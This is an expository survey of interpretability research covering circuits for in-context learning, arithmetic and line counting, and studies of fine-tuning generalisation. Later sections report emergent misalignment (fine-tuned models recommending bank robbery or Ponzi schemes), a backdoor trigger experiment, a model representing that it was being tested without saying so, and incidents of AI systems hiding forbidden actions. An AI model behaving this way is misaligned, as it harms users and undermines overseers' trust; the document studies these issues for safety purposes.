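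Olsson, Elhage and colleagues published the main early evidence in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), part of Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*. They explored the hypothesis that induction heads are the main mechanism behind all in-context learning. They measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, since a model that uses context should improve as it gets more of it. In models with at least two layers, this measure improved abruptly early in training, at the same time as induction heads formed. One-layer models, which cannot chain two heads, showed no such jump until the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer could do the matching. Ablating the induction heads in small models removed much of the benefit of context, but the evidence for large models was only correlational.

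### Function vectors

An induction head that copies exact matches cannot produce "slow" in the example above, because the word is not in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues suggested that looser versions, which match related tokens instead of identical ones, might account for more abstract patterns. Todd, Li and colleagues reported a different mechanism in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023).

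"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" (Todd et al., 2023) identifies attention heads that help a model infer a task from examples in its prompt. The researchers gave a model many prompts for one task, such as naming opposites, and averaged each head's output at the last token. They then shuffled the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer showed the task, and inserted one head's average output at a time as the model processed them. A few heads noticeably raised the probability of the correct answer. The sum of those heads' average outputs is called a function vector. When the researchers added it to the residual stream for a prompt with no examples, the model often performed the task anyway. With the vector for opposites, for example, "fast:" alone can lead to "slow". The vector represents an operation separately from the words it applies to, which would explain why a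 few examples are enough for new words.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function-vector heads by ablating each kind in 12 language models. Few-shot accuracy depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in the larger models. Many of these heads had behaved as induction heads earlier in training, and Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

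This overturns the broad form of the 2022 hypothesis for few-shot learning, although the two studies measured different things. Predicting the 500th token of ordinary text often involves repeated names and phrases, which induction heads handle well, whereas few-shot accuracy depends on working out a task. When the input is unfamiliar, an induction head can continue any sequence that has already appeared once in the context, but if a prompt's examples mostly select an operation the model has already learned, success depends on how general that operation is.

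### Attribution graphs

Researchers can see directly where an attention head attends, but much of a language model's computation takes place in its MLPs, which are harder to follow. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs to trace computation through the MLPs for one prompt at a time.

The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones, whereas an ordinary transcoder covers a single MLP. Replacing the MLPs with these features gives a "replacement model", which only approximates the original. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test was demanding because it used only prompts that the original answered correctly with less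 than 80 per cent confidence.

To study a particular prompt, the researchers add a correction wherever the features fail to reproduce the MLP's output. They also fix each head's attention pattern at its values in the original model. The resulting model matches the original's output exactly, but only because of the corrections, so the match is no evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

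With the attention patterns fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is its activity multiplied by a weight. If a "Digital" feature has an activity of 2 and the weight to another feature is 1.5, it contributes 3 to that feature's input, which is the sum of all such contributions. The graph shows these contributions as arrows. Even a short prompt can produce millions of them, so a program removes the least influential features. This typically cuts the number of features and other nodes by a factor of ten while losing about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes may remain, and researchers group them by hand.

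In one of the paper's examples, the model was given the "N" in the acronym of the National Digital Analytics Group and completed it with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model cannot have memorised its acronym. The graph contained three main paths, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each leading to features that promote that word's first letter in the right position. "National" had very little influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the attention heads attend, and their method does not explain where heads attend.

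An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers test it by changing features in that model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tested graphs this way in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small production model, using 30 million features. When the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin. The researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, since the California features came from a prompt that did not mention Dallas.

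### One operation in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The graphs shared a core in which features for "opposite" and "small" led to features for "large", while other features set the language of the answer. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 remained in all three simplified graphs.

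The researchers then took features for "synonym" from an English prompt and substituted them for the "opposite" features. In each language, the model produced a word similar in meaning to "small". They could also change "small" to "hot", or change the output language, without changing the rest of the computation. Lindsey and colleagues note that the features for "opposite" and "synonym" can be understood as function vectors. In this model at least, several languages share one operation, so the model does not need to learn it separately for each.

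The output changed only once the synonym features were about four times as strong as in the prompt they came from, and the main experiment used six times. Activity that strong may be unlike anything the model normally produces, so the swap shows more clearly what the features can do than how much they usually contribute. The researchers also compared, without intervening on the model, the features active for paragraphs on many topics with those active for their translations. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, and Claude 3.5 Haiku had more of it than a smaller model, particularly between languages with different scripts.

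### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The same method showed how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model, adds 36 and 59. The model uses two paths at once. One path estimates the size of the sum, with features for "near 36" and "near 60" leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other uses the last digits, with a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" leading to one for "the sum ends in 5". The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer.

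The last-digit path relies on a memorised table of one-digit sums, but the model uses each entry for many additions. Ten numbers below 100 end in 6 and ten end in 9, so the entry for 6 + 9 covers 100 different sums in that order. The model can therefore get the last digit right for a pair it never saw in training. Errors are more likely to come from the estimate. If the first path had arrived at 89 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 85 rather than 95. This kind of account predicts that many wrong answers will have the right last digit and be off by ten.

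The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in texts with no written sum. One was a table of astronomical observations in which each period lasted 38 or 39 minutes. One period began at minute 6, and the feature was active where the model predicted that it would end at minute 45. Another text was a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model predicted 1995 as the publication year, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

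The citation test is strong evidence for the shared computation that Sharkey and colleagues propose, because researchers found the feature in simple sums and it had the expected effect in a setting that looks nothing like one. The model can also use a sum as an intermediate step. For (4 + 5) × 3, features for 4 + 5 promote "9" as an output, but they also feed into the multiplication, and the model correctly answers 27. Researchers still don't know how the model recognises that a citation or a table calls for addition.

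When the researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the one, and then adding the tens. The graph for the original answer shows no such procedure. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain arithmetic from explanations in its training data but learns to do arithmetic by a separate process. A model's description of its own method is therefore poor evidence of how it will handle a new sum.

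### Heuristics or trigonometry

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that models including Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". They found a small set of neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and promote the answers that fit it. One neuron might promote every answer between 150 and 180, and another might respond when the first number is even. No single neuron computes the answer, but the right answer gets the most support when enough of them are active together. Ablating the neurons whose patterns matched a given problem especially reduced the model's accuracy on that problem.

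*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent a number as a point on a helix, which combines a straight component for size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The models add by combining the two numbers' positions, much as the modular-addition network does. On the circle that repeats every 10, for example, 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. These angles add up to 540 degrees, or 180 after removing a full turn, which is the position of every number ending in 5. On the circle that repeats every 100, the two numbers' angles add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95.

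Both studies include GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so differences between models cannot fully explain why the two accounts differ. The accounts may partly describe the same computation at different levels of detail. A neuron that responds when a sum ends in 5 responds to one part of the circle on which numbers repeat every 10, and a set of such neurons could cover the whole circle.

The accounts have different implications for unfamiliar sums. If a model relies on separate heuristics, it will do well where many of them overlap and badly where training left gaps, so it could get one sum wrong but neighbouring sums right. If it uses a helix, it should correctly add any two numbers whose positions are accurate, even if they never appeared together in training. This may not extend to larger numbers, because every circle in the helix repeats after 100. The numbers 50 and 150 have the same position on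 all the circles, and only the straight component differs between them. A model that had learned that component accurately only for small numbers could get the last two digits of a larger sum right and the hundreds wrong.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's wrong answers were most often off by exactly ten. An error on the larger circle could explain this, but so could a set of heuristics that gets the last digit right and the range wrong. The two paths in Claude would also produce such errors. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need sums where a specific heuristic is missing but both numbers have accurate positions on the helix.

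### Counting characters in a line

Old emails, court rulings and source code often have a maximum line width. To predict where a line will end, a language model has to work out how many characters the line already has, although its input is tokens with no lengths attached. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

In the paper's main example, the text wraps at 50 characters. The current line has 42 and the next word is "aluminum". With the space before it and the full stop after it, the word needs ten characters, so the model should break the line. If the next word were "tin", it would fit.

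Attention heads in the first two layers add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. The model represents the total as a position on a curve that winds through six dimensions of the residual stream. Ten features cover overlapping stretches of the curve, with one active from about 35 to 55 characters and the next from about 45 to 65. The curve is a compromise between a straight line, on which neighbouring counts would be too close together to distinguish unless the largest had enormous values, and a separate direction for each of 150 counts, which would take up too much space.

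At each line break, the model uses a similar curve to store the width of the line that just ended. Certain attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, then compare the current count with this stored width. A boundary head's weights rotate the curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. When the line is nearly full, the count lines up with the stored width, and the head attends strongly to the previous line break. The same rotation works all along the curve, so the head can detect the end of a line at many widths without a separate rule for each.

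The output of one such head is too similar at 5 and 17 remaining characters to distinguish them, but the model combines several heads that respond most strongly at different distances from the end of the line. Later layers compare the estimated remaining space with the length of the expected next word. They represent the two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, a classifier based on this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC-ROC of 0.91.

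Gurnee and colleagues tested the account by replacing the model's activity for 42 characters with its average activity for other counts. This changed whether the model broke the line, as expected. Removing the six dimensions substantially worsened predictions only when the next token was a line break.

The researchers then looked for an input that would cause the model to make a mistake. Some of the counting heads normally attend from one line break to the previous one, but on a wider range of text they sometimes attended to "@@" instead. In a git diff, a listing of code changes, "@@" marks the start of a section, so it can make sense to start counting there. The researchers reasoned that "@@" in ordinary prose might disrupt the count. They inserted it into the aluminium example without changing the length of the line, and the model no longer predicted the line break as it had before. The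 heads had divided their attention between the previous line break and "@@".

The researchers tried 180 pairs of characters to check whether any odd insertion would have the same effect. Most pairs moderately reduced the probability of a line break, originally 0.79, but usually left it as the top prediction. A few disrupted the prediction badly, and most of these were associated with code or used as separators. Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to have a larger effect. The "@@" insertion also misled the model when the researchers asked it directly which of two lines was shorter.

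This is better evidence than an explanation of answers already collected, because knowledge of the heads suggested a specific failure on an unusual input, and the model failed in that way. It also explains the error, since the model applied a rule that is useful in code to text where it does not belong. However, the researchers did not predict how large the effect would be, and they found the other disruptive pairs by trying them. The account also does not explain how the model determines the line width when earlier lines vary, or how it handles uncertainty in its count.

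### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. In one case study, the model selected a rhyming word before writing the line that ends with it, but the researchers found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, either the model did not plan the rhyme or the transcoder missed the features, and the researchers could not tell which.

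The corrections that make a graph match the original model have no interpretation, so whatever passes through them remains unexplained. The graph can also contain indirect effects that are absent from the original model. Interventions can miss these errors because the method guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final output.

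Attention is a larger gap, because the method fixes the attention patterns. A graph therefore shows what information a head moved but not why it attended to that position. For an induction head, a graph could show that the head copied "Quill" but not how it found the earlier "Zorb", which is the most important step. The same gap affects the multilingual example, where the features for "opposite" acted mainly by changing where heads attend. In July 2025 Anthropic published a way to explain attention patterns through interactions between features and to add this information to the graphs.

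Each graph also describes a single prompt, with attention patterns and corrections specific to that prompt. Researchers cannot use it to predict what the model will do with another prompt unless they can show that the same features play the same role there. They did this for the feature that adds 6 and 9, but most features in most graphs have not been tested this way.

### Neurons as units

Part of the problem is that the second model, a transcoder, has features that only approximate an MLP, whereas the MLP's own neurons reproduce it exactly. Researchers had mostly avoided neurons because circuits made of them seemed too large to understand.

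Arora and colleagues found that much of this size arose because earlier comparisons had used the MLP's final output, which mixes the contributions of many neurons. Measuring each neuron's activity before that mixing gave circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method for estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap between these circuits and those built from sparse autoencoders.

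They tested this on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars", which takes "have" where a singular subject would take "has". They chose the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and evaluated them on 40 held-out pairs. With about 200 neurons left intact and the rest set to their average activity, the model kept almost all of its preference for the correct verb. In a related model, they also found small groups of neurons that link a city to its state, and changing these altered the model's answer about the state capital. Claude's intermediate step for Dallas therefore has a counterpart in another model, found without a transcoder. But this method also fixes the attention patterns, so that gap remains.

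Individual neurons can respond to several unrelated things. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue that researchers should look at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it promotes the token "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but most of these represent related concepts, so the fact can still be interpreted from them.

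In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) present neurons as sparse, predictable units with short descriptions. One test used a Qwen model that activates only selected blocks of neurons, called experts, for each token. Keeping only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by just 2.9 per cent.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token under the same limit on added loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. The share was 37.9 per cent in the smallest Gemma 3 model and 21.5 per cent in the largest. Because larger models have so many more neurons, the number needed still rose, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. Even if every neuron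 has a simple description, an explanation of a large model's full output may therefore involve far more neurons than a person can follow. This does not rule out small circuits for narrow tasks such as verb agreement.

Neurons have also had mixed results in practical use. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The current evidence supports using neurons, which need no extra training, as units in a circuit. It does not show that a list of neurons and their descriptions would explain a whole model.

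### Anthropic's change of priorities

In the year before Lindsey's December 2026 update, Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed attribution graphs, moved away from seeking full accounts of its models. Such accounts had proved difficult, and safety work had become more urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more of what the model is doing. The team has also had to investigate incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. For these purposes, knowing what a model represented at a particular moment can be enough, even without knowing every step that produced that representation.

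Some newer tools translate a model's activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. The closer the rebuilt vector is to the original, the more information the description must contain. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model represented that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output. Training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, and the researchers checked their findings by other methods.

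Such a description can cover far more situations than a hand-built circuit, but it may show that a model represents a sum near 92 without showing how the model arrived at that estimate or what it will do with it. To use the description to predict the model's answer to a new input, researchers would still have to establish how that information affects the output.

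## How a narrow fine-tuning lesson spreads to other inputs

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a few thousand examples. Researchers choose what those examples teach, then compare the model before and after on unrelated inputs. Most of these experiments use a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which freezes the model's original weights *W* and trains two small matrices, *A* and *B*. For an input *x*, the adapted part of a layer outputs *Wx* + *BAx* instead of *Wx*. The *BAx* term contains everything the adapter has learned there, so researchers can examine it separately.

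### Out-of-context reasoning

Suppose the fine-tuning examples give distances and compass directions from "City 12345" to other cities, but never give the city's real name. After fine-tuning, some models can name the city and answer factual questions about it. This is out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses information scattered through its fine-tuning data when none of it is in the prompt.

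Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied several such tasks in Gemma 3 12B, an open model. In one, the model learned to pick the safe option in many invented scenarios where the options weren't labelled as safe or risky, and then had to describe its own attitude to risk.

An adapter on a single layer was enough, and often worked better than adapters on every layer. The vector that an adapter adds, *BAx*, could differ for every token. The researchers compared these vectors for 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all lay along the same line, so the adapter was acting much like a steering vector, a fixed vector added to a model's activations to shift its behaviour.

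The lesson may spread because the adapter adds a vector to every prompt, which also affects how the model describes itself. A rule that applied only to choices between options would not affect other prompts. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model already represents concepts such as caution, and that many of its circuits use those representations. In their account, fine-tuning pushes the activations towards one of these representations, which changes everything that depends on it.

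The researchers tested this by discarding the adapter and adding only its average vector. The model still showed out-of-context reasoning, though less reliably. Steering vectors trained from scratch did at least as well as adapters on all but one task. When they converted the "safe" vector into tokens, the top results included "cautious", "lowering", words for "reduce" in several languages, and "clarinet". The vectors for cities and functions gave no readable words.

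For cities, the researchers added the vector only where the code name appeared, so it worked more like a definition than a general push. The trained vectors hardly resembled the model's activity for "London" minus its activity for "City 12345", although using that difference as the vector also works in early layers. In a similar task with coded functions, repeated training runs produced different vectors. A vector can therefore produce the right behaviour without being the one the model normally uses for the concept.

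The exception was a backdoor task, in which the model had to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Adding a fixed vector produced even this conditional behaviour, apparently by changing what the last token attends to, so that the model picks up the trigger when it is present. But neither the vector nor the adapter enabled the model to report that it had a backdoor. The model could learn the narrow behaviour without any out-of-context reasoning, and the experiment cannot show whether a vector would explain such a report if a model made one.

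### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate of malicious answers depends heavily on the questions. Betley's team found a rate of 20 per cent on eight questions it had selected and 6 per cent on 48 it had fixed in advance.

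Harmless lessons can spread in a similar way. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model trained to give 19th-century bird names began to behave in general as if it lived in that century.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) extended the experiment to bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. Training on wrong answers produced broad misalignment in every subject, while training on correct answers to the same questions did not. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

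To find out what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and steered the model with each one. Ten had especially strong effects. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment. Its activity also separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

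One explanation is that a model learns during pretraining to represent many kinds of speaker. When it is fine-tuned on bad car advice, strengthening its representation of a malicious speaker reduces the training error by making such advice more likely. This also makes the model more likely to advise someone to rob a bank.

However, one feature does not explain all the changes. Steering a model with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but no more factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. Fine-tuning on obviously wrong advice strengthened features for sarcasm, and fine-tuning on subtly wrong advice strengthened one for understatement. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour exactly matched that of a model steered with a single feature.

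### A direction shared between models

A simpler method is to find a direction by subtracting a model's average activations over aligned answers from its average over misaligned ones. In 2025 Soligo and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned on different bad advice gave similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Nadaf found a similar overlap, 0.90, between the shifts in three fine-tuned versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 0.11 for random adapters.

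The models may share components as well as a direction. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned a smaller Qwen model separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked 368 attention heads by how far each one moved the original model towards the misaligned direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. The researchers then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the original model's output:

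| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | With the top five heads restored | With five random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random heads came from the same layers, so the result depends on which heads the researchers restored. But the test used only nine prompts, and a good deal of misalignment remained. The researchers also calculated all three directions from answers written by the medical model, which may have made the models look more alike than they are.

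A shared direction might exist before fine-tuning or arise during it. Nadaf tested the original model by running it on the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, any difference in the model's activity reflected who was supposed to be speaking. The sets of directions found for four unrelated subjects overlapped. Adding these directions to the original model caused as many as 45.4 per cent of its answers to be misaligned, while a random vector of the same size had no such effect. This is good evidence that the directions existed before fine-tuning, at least in this model, but it does not show whether they came from pretraining or from the later training that turned the model into an assistant.

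The directions are less universal than the early results suggested. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained on medical and financial advice had similar directions, but that the direction from insecure code was almost perpendicular to the medical one. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own direction reduced misalignment from 4.48 to 1.30 per cent, while removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised misalignment to 15.28 per cent. The high similarities in earlier work may partly reflect the format of the data, because people ask what to do in all the advice datasets.

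### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

A model could in principle learn to give bad advice about money and behave normally otherwise, but it would need to detect the subject as well as change its answers. Giving bad advice on every subject requires only the change in answers. If the original model already has a suitable direction, strengthening it is a simple way to fit the data, much as the Fourier circuit is a more efficient way to fit an addition table than memorising it.

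The evidence for this is still limited. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, cite work by Soligo and colleagues that found the general solution easier to reach than the narrow one, using measures of efficiency and stability. To find a narrow solution, Zhang's team varied how the learning rate changed during training and looked for runs that fitted the bad financial advice at least as well as others but behaved better elsewhere. The apparent differences between runs shrank as the team tested more answers. The study used one model and one dataset, so a narrow solution may exist that these training schedules did not reach.

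OpenAI's experiments with reinforcement learning support the same conclusion. A grader gave the model only a score for each answer, which conveys much less information than a worked example. Rewarding bad advice still produced broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, saved copies of their models throughout training on insecure code. Where misalignment appeared, it became detectable only after the models had learned an average of 93 per cent of the narrow task. This delay resembles the late change in grokking, but it is hard to interpret because the study measured only behaviour.

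A model's internals may change before its behaviour does. When only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, OpenAI's toxic-persona feature was already more active, although the model still scored zero for misalignment. Nadaf found that, at the first training step, insecure code shifted the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the same code framed as teaching material. But a step on harmless chat shifted it even further, so this measure is not specific to bad data.

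### Removing directions during training

If a lesson spreads because training strengthens a particular direction, making that direction unavailable should change how the model generalises. This is the idea behind concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025. Researchers first choose directions that seem to represent the unwanted concept. During fine-tuning they remove each one from the residual stream. For a direction *u* of length 1, they replace the activation vector *h* with

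*h* − (*h* · *u*)*u*.

For example, if *h* is (5, 0) and *u* is (0.6, 0.8), the new vector is (3.2, −2.4), which is perpendicular to *u*. Strengthening the direction can no longer reduce the training error, so the model has to fit the examples in some other way. The researchers stop removing the direction after training.

Schreiber and Goldstein report that CAFT reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in the two models its inventors tested. CAFT leaves the training data unchanged, so the result shows that the internal directions available to a model help determine how it generalises from the same examples. To use CAFT, someone must interpret the features and choose which to remove.

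Nadaf applied a similar method to the directions from the original Qwen model. Removing them during training cut misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, so the intervention may have prevented it from learning the lesson at all, instead of confining the lesson to one subject. Removing the same directions only after training eliminated about a third of the misalignment. Either the finished model had other ways of producing misalignment, or the later intervention was too weak.

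BLOCK-EM kept the narrow and broad lessons apart more successfully. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, selected 20 autoencoder features that could both cause and reduce misalignment. For a feature that promotes misalignment, they added a penalty proportional to

max(0, activity in the fine-tuned model − activity in the original)².

Features that promote misalignment were penalised by the square of any increase in their value, so a rise from 2 to 5 added 9 to the penalty, while a fall from 2 to 1 added nothing. Features that suppress misalignment were penalised for decreases instead. In Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over six subjects, these penalties reduced misalignment by 93 per cent and performance on the narrow task by only about 4 per cent. The features came from a model trained on bad financial advice but worked for the other subjects too.

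With longer training, the misalignment came back. It disappeared again when Ustaomeroglu and Qu restored the original model's activity at the layer where they had applied the penalty. They searched that layer again and found more features that could cause misalignment, and penalising these as well kept the rate lower. Longer training had therefore brought the misalignment back through features other than the first 20.

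Preventing unwanted generalisation is also easier than preserving the wanted kind. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inoculation Adapters* that a method that blocks all generalisation will look good if the only goal is to keep a bad lesson narrow. They used training data with two traits that both spread, such as reckless advice written in French, and tried to stop the recklessness from spreading while still letting the French spread. Averaged over nine such tests, CAFT did worse than the best methods, though the margins of error were wide.

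Those methods supply the unwanted trait during training instead of removing it. An inoculation adapter, for example, is already trained to be reckless, so training puts less pressure on a second adapter alongside it to become reckless. The researchers then discard the first adapter. A related technique adds a prompt asking for the bad behaviour to the training data, but Riché and colleagues found that similar prompts could bring the behaviour back later. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) likewise found that common remedies can leave misalignment that appears only in particular contexts.

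### Which models and which questions

Replications in 2026 gave mixed results. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, but among 12 open models trained on insecure code, only Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) showed it consistently. Other teams have produced it in much smaller models by training them on bad advice, so a model does not have to be large to show it. Most of the evidence about the models' internals comes from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, apart from OpenAI's work on GPT-4o.

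The original control, in which insecure code framed as teaching material did not cause misalignment, does not always replicate either. When Nadaf trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code, 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of its answers were misaligned. When the same code was framed as teaching material, the rate was slightly higher, at 4.5 to 8.0 per cent.

Superficial properties of the data also matter. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice, keeping the content the same, misalignment fell by 52.5 per cent on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but that this was largely an effect of differences in response length. OpenAI had also found a quick cure, in which about 120 examples of secure code left only 0.1 per cent of answers misaligned. That test is worth repeating with responses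 of matched length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) reports that researchers still disagree about why narrow data generalises so broadly.

A shared direction accounts for a change across many subjects, but it does not predict which questions the change will affect most. Li and colleagues found that the original model's activations partly predict this. They averaged those activations over the training prompts and measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average, using 1 minus the cosine similarity. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering. This figure somewhat overstates how well distance predicts harmfulness, because the researchers averaged the scores of up to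 20 prompts at a time and reported the best layer, although many other layers showed the same pattern.

They argue that this counts against the persona explanation, because telling a model to act evil produced no such pattern on average. But in one of the four models they compared, that instruction produced a pattern as strong as the one from fine-tuning. The two explanations are also compatible if fine-tuning strengthens a persona more on prompts that resemble the training data.

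Distance from the training data stops predicting harmfulness when a question's wording changes but its meaning does not. Adding a random token to the end of a question could considerably change how harmful the answers were, and distance did not predict these changes. A direction fitted to predict them did better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75. However, fitting it required scored answers from the fine-tuned model, whereas measuring distance requires only the original model and the training data.

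## Whether internals predict behaviour on unseen inputs

Researchers developed most of the explanations so far after seeing the answers they were explaining. Gurnee and colleagues instead predicted in advance, from the counting heads, that "@@" would disrupt a line count, but their prediction covered only one kind of input to one model. Three other studies tested predictions on whole sets of unfamiliar inputs, two of them across dozens or hundreds of networks.

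### A simplified copy that matches only on familiar inputs

Interpretability researchers often compress a network's activations before trying to understand them, for example by keeping only the few directions in which they vary most. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) put the compressed activations back into the network and checked whether its answers stayed the same.

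The main test used strings of nested brackets, such as `([]{})`, with 20 types of bracket. Small two-layer transformers were trained on 200,000 strings, nested at most ten deep, then tested on whether they could predict a closing bracket at least ten positions after the bracket it closes.

The networks appeared to do this in two steps. The first layer computes the depth at each position, which is the number of brackets opened so far minus the number closed. The second layer's attention head then finds the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. In `([{}]`, the depths are 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1. The current depth is 1 and the only opening bracket at depth 1 is `(`, so the next closing bracket must be `)`.

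An attention head finds its target by comparing a vector at the current position, the query, with a vector at each earlier position, the key. In these networks, both had 32 dimensions. Friedman and colleagues collected keys and queries from 1,000 training strings and used singular value decomposition to find the directions in which they varied most. With only four of these directions kept, the copy matched nearly 100 per cent of the original's predictions on strings that had the same pattern of opening and closing brackets as a training string but different bracket types. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the copy's predictions differed considerably. Grouping similar keys and queries into clusters produced a similar gap.

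The copy still distinguished odd depths from even ones, but it separated depths two apart less clearly. In `([]`, a head that only distinguishes odd from even depths still finds the right bracket, because `(` is the only opening bracket at an odd depth. In `([{}]`, the most recent opening bracket at an odd depth is `{`, so the same head would wrongly predict `}`. A crude feature can therefore be enough for simple strings, and only harder strings show that the network was using a finer one. Singular value decomposition can discard the finer feature because it ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them, which may be only weakly related to how much those directions affect the answers.

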